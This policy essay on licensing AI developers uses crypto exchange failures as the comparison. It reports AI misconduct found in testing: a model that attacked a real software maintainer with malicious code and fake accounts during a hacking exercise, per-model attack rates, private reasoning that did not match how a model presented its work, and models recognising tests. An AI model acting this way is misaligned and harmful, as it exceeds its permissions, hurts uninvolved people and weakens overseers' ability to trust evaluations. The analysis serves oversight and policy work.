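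Suppose four customers have 5, 3, 8 and 4 bitcoins. The exchange adds the first two balances to get 8 and the last two to get 12, then publishes the total of 20 and a hash derived from all four balances. The customer with 8 bitcoins receives her neighbor's hash and balance (4) and the other pair's hash and subtotal (8). If she combines these with her own balance and gets the published hash, the exchange counted her balance. If the exchange's wallets hold at least 20 bitcoins, it appears solvent.

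An insolvent exchange can still pass by leaving some customers off the list, which only those customers would notice. If a random 1% of customers check, an exchange that leaves out 100 customers has a 37% chance of going undetected, and one that leaves out 500 has less than a 1% chance. But a dishonest exchange would leave out accounts that nobody has opened in years, whose owners are unlikely to check.

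The exchange could also understate the total it owes customers by including a negative balance. FTX had such a balance because Alameda owed it about $8 billion. If FTX had subtracted that debt from what it owed everyone else, its published total would have been about $8 billion too low.

The check leaves out debts to anyone other than customers. An exchange that has 20 bitcoins and owes 20 to customers and 10 to a lender is insolvent, but it passes. An exchange that owes customers 20 bitcoins and owns only 12 could also pass if it borrowed 8 on Sunday, signed the messages on Monday and returned the coins on Tuesday.

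An examiner can catch a lost key more easily if the exchange has to sign a message with it. Publishing a wallet's address doesn't prove that the exchange can access the wallet, as Zondacrypto's inaccessible wallet showed. The message also needs a current date or a phrase chosen by the examiner, because the exchange could otherwise reuse one it signed before losing the key. A valid signature shows that the exchange had the key when it signed, but the exchange could still lose it afterward.

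A supervisor can close most of these gaps. It can choose the date without warning, demand the full customer list, read loan contracts and bank statements, and check every company in the group at the same time. Fraudsters might still forge documents, but the examiner knows what a complete answer would look like.

### Whether a model lacks a dangerous ability

A license for an AI model might include a claim that the model can't do some dangerous thing, such as break into a well-defended company network. To check this, examiners switch off the model's safeguards, give it tasks of that kind and see whether it succeeds. One success disproves the claim, but failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more time.

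On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which can test only the models that developers share with it, published a good example of what an examiner can verify. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that, unlike its earlier test networks, had no deliberate weak route for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

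The 23 successes are strong evidence that the two Astra models can attack a hardened network, but weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that nobody was defending the network, that it was smaller than most corporate networks, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

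An examiner can learn much less from Sol's failures. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A regulator that based a license on Sol's result could honestly state only that the model failed in those attempts.

OpenAI handled this problem well in August. Its top risk level for cyber abilities, "Critical", includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. This was more honest than claiming that the model was below the threshold, and AISI's results later supported the Critical rating.

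A model's ability to help build biological weapons is harder to test because examiners can't let anyone build one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1.

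In November 2026, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

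Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each major release, agreed with the decision but doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also asked what score would have been high enough to cross the threshold. Without a set score for biology, the decision depends on the judgment of the company that wants to sell the model, which is a serious problem for licensing. By contrast, an exchange under the 2024 Bahamian law knows exactly what level of capital triggers a warning to its supervisor. An authority could set a score beforehand, but it would have to guess, because nobody knows which score corresponds to a usable weapon.

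### Whether the safeguards hold

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer may claim that its safeguards keep customers from using that ability. Safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Examiners test these safeguards by trying to get around them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated tests, jailbreak attempts by its own staff and by outsiders, and regression tests, which repeat attacks that worked on earlier models.

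These methods find only the attacks that testers think of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reflects this limit by stating that the company had not found evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", which leaves open whether one exists.

Even a perfect score allows for many failures. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

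(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

If an examiner runs 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 tests can't show that. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate that tests without a failure leave plausible is 3 divided by the number of tests, so an examiner would need about three million such tests to rule out a rate above one in a million.

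The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Examiners might run 100 scenarios ten times each, but if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3%. Similarly, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed cases of research sabotage by four models, but the number and variety of its tests limit how reassuring that result is.

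The calculation also assumes that tests match real use. Ordinary customers may never come across a jailbreak, but a criminal who finds one will use it repeatedly and may share it. A safeguard that failed once in a million conversations last week could fail almost every time this week for people who know the jailbreak.

### When a model suspects a test

Examiners also want to know how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm. AISI considers testing this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what a model can do. One difficulty is that the model may detect the test.

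In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the model attacked a real person unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. This was the most severe case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

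Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this was an honest mistake. AISI's researchers replayed the situation with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack every time, though when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

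Interviews exposed false credentials in Estonia, but interviewing Mythos 5 would have given an examiner the wrong answer. Reading a model's private reasoning also helps. In another test, AISI looked at cases in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage already in its task history. In 65% of them, the model's private reasoning did not match how it presented its work.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

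| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
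| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

An examiner should not treat Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 alike, even though both scored zero. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if doing so were easier.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but their output was also much more likely to mention that they might be in a test of their behavior, which Mythos 5's output did in only 2% of runs. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. GPT-6 Astra's score is also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output stated that its tool results were fabricated.

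Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. Examiners would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, while the rate in real use would be 5%. Running more of the same tests would only make them more confident in the wrong number. An exchange that borrows coins for inspection day creates the same kind of error, and a surprise inspection catches it. The equivalent for AI is a test that the model can't distinguish from real work, and such tests are getting harder to build.

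### Whether the weights are secure

A developer may also claim that nobody can steal its model's weights. An examiner can read the access logs, check what limits the amount of data leaving the network, hire specialists to attempt a theft, and ask who can copy the weights. Most of this is ordinary security auditing, so examiners have much more experience with it than with testing a model's behavior.

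A lack of known thefts is weak evidence that an AI developer's security is good. When someone steals bitcoins, the public ledger shows the transfer, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out.

Security findings also go out of date as attackers improve. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into Zero Energy for less than the price of a hotel room. AISI's test does not show that these models could steal weights from a developer with a good security team. But a network that withstood expert attackers in the spring may need another test by autumn, even if its owner has changed nothing.

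### Whether the company follows its policy

Checking whether a company follows its safety policy is the closest of these tasks to traditional supervision. The examiner reads the policy, then compares it with logs, internal messages and staff interviews.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August and downgraded its February verdict. An examiner might have found the lapse by asking for a list of every system running without the classifiers, but would have missed it by reading only the policy.

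Companies can also overlook problems in their own records. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluation group, and found a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside review therefore helped the company find an incident it had missed. Outside examiners with deep access have also found gaps in a developer's internal monitoring.

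A company can pass this check by following a bad policy, or by changing a policy that has become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may have been improvements, but a license certifying that a company follows its policy should specify which version.

### Certifying a model or its developer

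A certificate for a model and a certificate for a developer can't replace each other, because the first describes one product and the second describes how a company works.

A developer can release one model as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. A certificate for Fable's safeguards would be misleading if a company applied it to Mythos.

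A new version can also behave very differently from the previous one. In AISI's simulations, the attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this increase. A customer who relied on tests of the previous versions would have overestimated the attack rate of Mythos 5.1 and underestimated that of GPT-6 Astra. AISI may not get to test the next version before its release, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

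Certificates for released models also do not cover models that a developer keeps for itself. In December 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model scoring 186.3 on a capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best public model. The difference is about the same as that between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A supervisor that examined only public models would miss the stronger one, as the Bahamian commission missed Alameda.

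A certificate for the developer would cover its internal models, security and staff conduct. But the public might assume that officials had tested everything the developer sells, including models released after the last inspection.

### What a license could honestly say

A regulator could use a license to report specific checks and their dates, but could not honestly certify that a developer or a model is safe. The periods in this table are rough judgments.

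| Subject | Honest claim | How long it holds | What should end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange's solvency | On this date, the firm controlled enough assets to cover every debt the examiner found | That day, so the examiner should repeat the check often | A lost key, a large new loan or blocked withdrawals |
| Dangerous ability | This model failed these tasks, with these tools and this much time | About six months | Further training, better tools or a success elsewhere |
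| Safeguards | Testers attacked this configuration for a stated time and found no serious way around it | About three months | A working jailbreak or looser safeguards |
| Security of weights | The developer withstood these kinds of attack | A year at most | A breach, a new data center or a jump in attackers' abilities |
| Company policy | The company followed this version during this past period, apart from listed lapses | Always, but only for that period | Evidence that the records were incomplete |

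A claim about what a model can do should expire even if the model stays the same, because users keep finding better ways to prompt it and better tools to connect it to. Six months may be too long for a claim about hacking ability to remain valid, given how much changed between April and November.

Any further training should void the claims about a model's abilities and safeguards until examiners repeat the tests. The same should apply if the developer gives the model internet access that it lacked in the tests, or much more time to work than the tests allowed. A developer that opens a model to the public after testing it for use by a few vetted customers should need a new safeguards check, because many more people will try to get around the safeguards.

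Changes to safeguards are harder to judge. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests. The aim was to stop blocking harmless questions, so the model may have lost much less than 85% of its protection, or almost none of it. An examiner would need to run a new test to find out how much was lost.

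If every small change voided a license, developers would have a reason to delay fixes, including fixes for jailbreaks. A sensible rule would let them tighten a safeguard immediately and repeat the standard tests afterward, but require the tests before they loosen one. Publishing the weights should permanently void the safeguards claim, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's classifiers and train it to stop refusing.

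## Safeguards for a country that wants to host AI developers

A country can host an AI developer without officially approving it. If it does grant a license, or attaches license-like conditions to a data-center permit, it can learn from how the crypto approvals failed.

| Company | What officials checked | What failed | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Digital Markets, The Bahamas | Owners, managers, business plan, money-laundering controls | The group lent customers' assets to its owner's trading firm | CoinDesk, from a leaked balance sheet |
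| Small exchanges, Estonia | Criminal convictions | Some blocked withdrawals and kept the money | Their customers |
| Garantex, Estonia | Convictions, reputation and a local office | It had not properly verified more than 90% of its customers | Government inspectors, on site |
| Zondacrypto, Estonia | Mostly paperwork about money laundering | It could not repay its customers | An auditor of its 2021 accounts |
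| Unnamed exchange, Malta | The full MiCA requirements | Important problems were unresolved when it got its license | European reviewers |
| Hodlnaut, Singapore | Money-laundering controls and technology risks | It froze withdrawals | Its customers |

The licensing authority was the first to notice the problem in only one of these six cases, Garantex, and only after it had sent inspectors. This count slightly understates how often supervisors notice first, because problems they catch early rarely become famous. For example, few people have heard of the applicant that withdrew in 2023 after Singapore's central bank questioned its suspicious-transaction reports.

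### Models that are not for sale

A country that hosts AI developers would repeat The Bahamas' mistake with FTX if it examined only the subsidiary that sells a model and ignored the parent company that trained it and the models the group keeps for itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

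A small state can't force a parent company in California to hand over records, but it can refuse to license the subsidiary until the parent agrees in writing to provide them. The agreement should require the parent to list every model above a set level of ability that any company in the group trains or uses, what each model is used for, and who has tested it. It should also cover companies outside the group that have the same controlling owner. FTX did not own Alameda, but Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both, so an agreement limited to FTX and its subsidiaries would have missed Alameda.

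If the parent later breaks the agreement, the host country's main sanction is to suspend the license, which will hurt the country itself if it depends on that one developer. The agreement is still worth having, because if the parent refuses to sign, the host learns something important about it before the data center is built.

### What the license should admit

When Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit revoked Zondacrypto's license, it explained that it had no mandate to check customers' assets. That explanation should have been on the license from the start. An AI license could read:

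In March 2027, officials tried for four weeks to get around version 4's safeguards and found no serious way to do so. They did not test what the model can do without safeguards, examine the company's internal models, or check the security of its parent company.

The supervisor should publish this text online with each finding's expiry date, and require the company to include the second sentence whenever it advertises the license. Most consumers will skip it. Hospitals, banks and insurers are more likely to read it, and mistakes by these customers would hurt the most people.

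### On-site inspection and limits on growth

In Estonia, interviews exposed false credentials that had looked fine on paper. An AI examiner likewise needs to work in the developer's office, choose which logs to open and run the searches, because even an honest company can overlook an incident in its own records. Surprise visits help keep staff from preparing, but a model may recognize a test even when its developer didn't expect one. Examiners should therefore spend much of each visit on records of the model's ordinary work.

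A company can take on customers while it waits for regulators to finish their checks, as Tokenize Xchange did in Singapore. A host country could instead let a new developer start with a small share of its planned computing power and a list of vetted business customers, then lift each limit when examiners finish the relevant check. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar for the whole industry on November 30, 2026. According to VandeHei and Allen, they want labs to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold of ability.

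A limit is useful only if the supervisor learns quickly when a company exceeds it, and Singapore reprimanded Three Arrows long after the breaches. An AI supervisor can use the data center's electricity meter as a cheap check, since the developer doesn't control it. But the meter can't show what the chips are doing or for whom, which is a serious gap because one criminal with a few hundred dollars of access to a strong hacking model could do more damage than a million people asking for recipes. The list of vetted customers is therefore more important than the limit on computing power.

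### An independent supervisor with few licenses

The Bahamas, El Salvador and Britain each had a public body that helped both to promote an industry and to oversee it. A country that wants to host AI developers should give these two jobs to separate bodies. The head of the supervisory body should serve a fixed term, and ministers should not be able to dismiss that person over a licensing decision.

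The way a government funds its supervisor can also affect licensing decisions. Suppose a supervisor receives $500,000 for every license it grants. If it turns down 5 of 20 applicants, it loses $2.5 million, which may be a large part of its budget. An application fee that the company pays whatever the outcome removes this incentive to approve applicants. A budget that parliament sets for several years protects the supervisor from a government annoyed by a refusal.

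Estonia licensed far more firms than its inspectors could visit. A country that hosts AI developers should prevent this by setting a legal limit on the number of licenses per examiner. Once the supervisor reaches the limit, it must hire more examiners before it can approve another firm. The limit will sometimes keep out a good company, and ministers will complain, but licensing firms that nobody has time to supervise misleads the public.

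### Incident reports and whistleblowers

An FTX insider alerted the Bahamian commission only after withdrawals had stopped, though several of his colleagues had known about the problem much earlier. For a supervisor to get such a warning months sooner, companies must be required to report problems and their staff must have a safe way to do so.

Most frontier AI rules already require developers to report incidents. CSIS compared nine American and international frameworks and found that New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with severity. Whistleblower protection is also common, although New York's law and the voluntary commitments AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024 lack it.

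A small host should not copy the American definitions of catastrophic risk, which require more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model could shut down every hospital in a small country without reaching either threshold. Incident reports should also cover near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but did no harm. Companies will hide near misses if they fear punishment for each one, so the supervisor should reserve penalties for late or false reports.

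The host country's whistleblower law won't protect an engineer in San Francisco, who probably has the most to report. The group agreement can help by requiring the parent not to punish anyone who contacts the host's supervisor, and to release staff from confidentiality agreements that would prevent them from doing so. An American court might not enforce these terms, but the host could suspend the license if the parent broke them.

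### Money to pay for harm

A local AI subsidiary could have as few assets as Zondacrypto turned out to have, because the parent owns the model and the group can send profits abroad. If the subsidiary has $1 million and the model causes $100 million of damage, victims will recover at most 1% of their losses unless they can also collect from the parent.

Limited assets also make a company less careful. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by 5 percentage points. The precaution saves society $50 million in expected losses, but a developer with only $10 million to lose saves just $500,000 and has no financial reason to pay for it. If the developer has had to put up $200 million of security, it saves $10 million, well above the precaution's cost.

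The security can be insurance, a deposit, or a guarantee from the developer's parent company. One advantage of insurance is that insurers may charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has little history of large ones, so they may exclude the worst accidents or refuse to sell cover. A deposit is simple but expensive. A parent's guarantee costs the developer least, but is only as good as the host's ability to enforce it abroad. A sensible host would ask for a deposit large enough to pay victims quickly and a guarantee for the rest.

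None of this helps if the host has exempted the developer from lawsuits, as El Salvador does on some conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that obeying AI law should not protect companies from liability, and that they should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this argument and agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough. It clearly isn't when the damage from a disaster exceeds any company's assets.

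### A shutdown that works without the parent

FTX's Japanese customers had to wait for their coins because their exchange depended on the group's systems. A host country needs to know that a local AI data center can shut down safely without help from abroad. The developer should write a plan that covers who can cut off the model, how operators will secure its weights and logs, and what hospitals and tax offices will use instead. The supervisor should test the plan in a drill every year, since an untested plan may well leave out something obvious.

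CSIS found that American lawmakers have become less supportive of requiring developers to build in a full shutdown. A "kill switch" requirement was one of the most controversial parts of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one. But a host country could demand much less, because it needs control only of the machines on its own soil, while the vetoed bill would have covered a developer's models and modified copies of them.

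The plan is useful even if the host never orders a shutdown. Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer after the US order of June 2026, and a hospital that had practiced working without them would have been better prepared.

### Warning other countries

Companies that lost licenses in Estonia applied in Lithuania. Suppose an unsound AI developer has a 20% chance of fooling any one host country. If it applies to five that don't share their findings, its chance of getting at least one license is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the later hosts know what the first one found, the chance falls back toward 20%.

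Host countries should therefore share records of refusals, revocations and applications that companies withdrew under questioning. They should also share the reasons, because otherwise one authority's mistake could shut a sound company out everywhere. Applicants should be able to see and respond to their entries, and each authority should still make its own decision. Poland's warning to Cyprus about Zondacrypto worked without such a system, but it depended on one official choosing to intervene.

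Peer review can catch an authority's mistakes, as it did in Malta, but the reviewers there arrived after the company had its license. A new AI supervisor could invite examiners from two or three other countries to review its first application before it decides. This would require some travel and delay the decision by a few weeks.

### Amodei's plan for Congress

Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026). He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026) sets out the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Several of the principles match the lessons from crypto, and a host country could adopt parts of them without waiting for Congress.

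| Principle | What Amodei proposes for the US | What a small host could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Demand the same documents as a license condition |
| Testing | Mandatory tests by agencies or licensed third parties, and government power to block releases, training and internal use | Test the version on sale locally and close local services |
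| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders at each company with "roughly employee-like access" | Place one in the local office |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve future ones | Ban that work in local data centers |
| Pacing | Limits on how fast abilities advance across the industry | Almost nothing |

In light of Alameda, the power to block internal training is the most important part, because it covers what a company does before it has a product to sell. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. This is reasonable after the unpublished order of June, though a company with many lawyers can use such a process to delay decisions.

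Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It works with embedded evaluators and waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, so the company's own wait is less than a quarter of what he would require of everyone. He has a fair reason for the difference, since a company that waits alone falls behind competitors that don't. For the same reason, a host country should expect little from voluntary promises.

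In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of outside monitors at Anthropic to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator invited by the company can only write an unwelcome report and hope the company acts on it. A host country's license can add the threat of punishment if it gives evaluators a right to stay and makes it an offense to mislead them.

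### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He wrote that large labs can afford the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

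The arithmetic supports him on fixed costs. If assessments and outside tests cost $5 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in sales pays 0.025% of its revenue, and a start-up with $20 million in sales pays 25%. A bank that had adapted 50 small models for its own use would pay $250 million. Fixed costs under Estonia's 2022 law probably drove out some honest small crypto exchanges.

But Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, so neither the start-up nor the bank would pay unless it trained one. The difficult case is a small company that downloads a powerful open-weight model and removes its safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such systems. A rule would cover this company if it depended on what the model can do rather than on the developer's size. Such a rule is also the fairest way to spare harmless small models, provided the supervisor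 offers a cheap preliminary test to identify them.

Sacks has a stronger case if the charge is that incumbents write the details in their own favor. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft in October that would let the government act against advanced models only over imminent, catastrophic risks. Amodei's November test, "an unacceptable risk to the public", sounds broader. Lawmakers should ask why the wording changed. A host country should have someone independent of the applicant draft its license conditions.

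Sacks's alternative is weaker than his criticism. In September he said it was up to developers to make sure their technology is safe, and described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Developers do know their models best, but FTX also knew its own accounts best, and that did not protect its customers.

### Private verifiers

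A country without enough examiners may want to rely on private ones. California has spent two years working out how to do this, and its first attempt was bad. Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer would have had a defense against lawsuits for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies. Each body would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not have changed its plan for certifying developers.

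That version combined El Salvador's protection from lawsuits with TRUSTe's incentive to please paying members. A developer would have picked the most lenient certifier and received legal immunity once certified. The committee also warned that immunity discourages companies from taking care and leaves injured people to bear their own losses.

Lawmakers removed the immunity before the governor signed the law on September 9, 2026 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*). The final law includes good protections against the halo effect. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in their reports. The agency must also publish a prominent statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an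 audit took place is relevant but not conclusive.

The law does not require developers to hire a verifier, so a developer that expects to fail can choose not to. Verifiers must report their methods and funding each year, but not which clients failed. A supervisor needs to know which developers the verifiers turned away, as with Malta's private agents.

A companion law requires California to create a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. An Illinois law goes further by requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). This requirement covers developers that would otherwise avoid audits, but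 it makes the choice of auditor even more important. CSIS found that lawmakers had dropped similar requirements from earlier California and New York bills before they became law.

BSA, the software industry's trade association, called a California framework for verifiers premature, even after welcoming amendments in August that removed a planned state commission and state-written safety standards. Nobody has settled how to measure many AI risks, though the commission might have settled how to measure some of them.

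The most persistent objection is that AI developers pay the organizations that verify them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives an example. When the evaluation group METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those that broke in. There is no sign that this softened METR's findings, and a small nonprofit might not have been able to investigate without the credits. But a host country can't tell from the outside whether a verifier held back.

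California's law allows verifiers to accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess and forbids any payment that depends on the result, but a verifier could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year. A host could reduce that incentive by collecting the fee from the developer, choosing the verifier itself, and repeating a sample of the tests with its own staff. A small state will probably have to let developers fund the testing, because $400,000 would pay for only four examiners at $100,000 a year each.

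### The Paris Call and a global framework

A small host would gain more from shared testing than a large country would, because it can afford little testing of its own. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

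The alerts are the useful part for a host, which might otherwise learn about an incident from the news. The phrase "where appropriate" lets the company decide whether testing is appropriate. A host could make keeping the promises in the Call a license condition and replace that phrase with a list of which models must be tested and when.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. A global framework could give small states access to test reports that no developer would send to any one of them alone. But a year is very little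 time to develop one, and the US would have to let its companies take part. Small hosts would do better to start with an agreement among themselves, since five of them wouldn't need anyone else's permission to pool their examiners and refuse to undercut each other.

### Resilience and the cost to small states

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say the most neglected defense against AI risks is societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change.

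A small state has a strong argument for putting defenses before licensing. Backup systems in hospitals and well-patched government networks help protect against misuse of any developer's models, including those a criminal runs from another continent, and the state can fund them without anyone's consent. A license covers only the companies that apply for one. If a government can afford either decent backups or a licensing office, but not both, it should buy the backups and not issue licenses.

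A government that has decided to attract developers still needs to supervise them, even if its systems are resilient. Good backups don't help a foreign customer understand what an official seal means, and they don't stop a data center from serving criminals abroad. The government can also use incident reports to see which defenses the country needs next.

A host that has attracted a large project can afford supervision. Twelve examiners at $150,000 each cost $1.8 million a year, and another $5 million would buy a fair amount of outside testing. A 100-megawatt data center can earn over $2 billion a year, so a levy of about 0.3% of its revenue would cover both. A country with only a few start-ups has no such income and would need to share a supervisor with its neighbors. Finding twelve qualified examiners may be harder than paying them, as Estonia found when it wanted to hire inspectors.

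### Twelve examiners and one application

Suppose a small state with twelve examiners receives an application from the local subsidiary of an American frontier developer. The subsidiary plans to run a 100-megawatt data center and sell the developer's newest model to businesses in the region. It submits audited accounts, a safety policy and a certificate for its AI management practices.

| Question | What the examiners can do alone | What they must borrow | When to refuse |
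|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the subsidiary? | Read contracts and accounts, interview directors | Records from the parent's home country | The parent won't sign the group agreement |
| Is the data center secure? | Visit, read access logs, hire a team to attempt a break-in | Findings on security at headquarters | The subsidiary can't say who is able to copy the weights |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Attack the version on sale locally | Jailbreaks that other testers have found but not published | A serious jailbreak works and the developer won't delay the launch |
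| What can the model do without safeguards? | Very little | A full report from a specialist institute | No independent body has tested this version |
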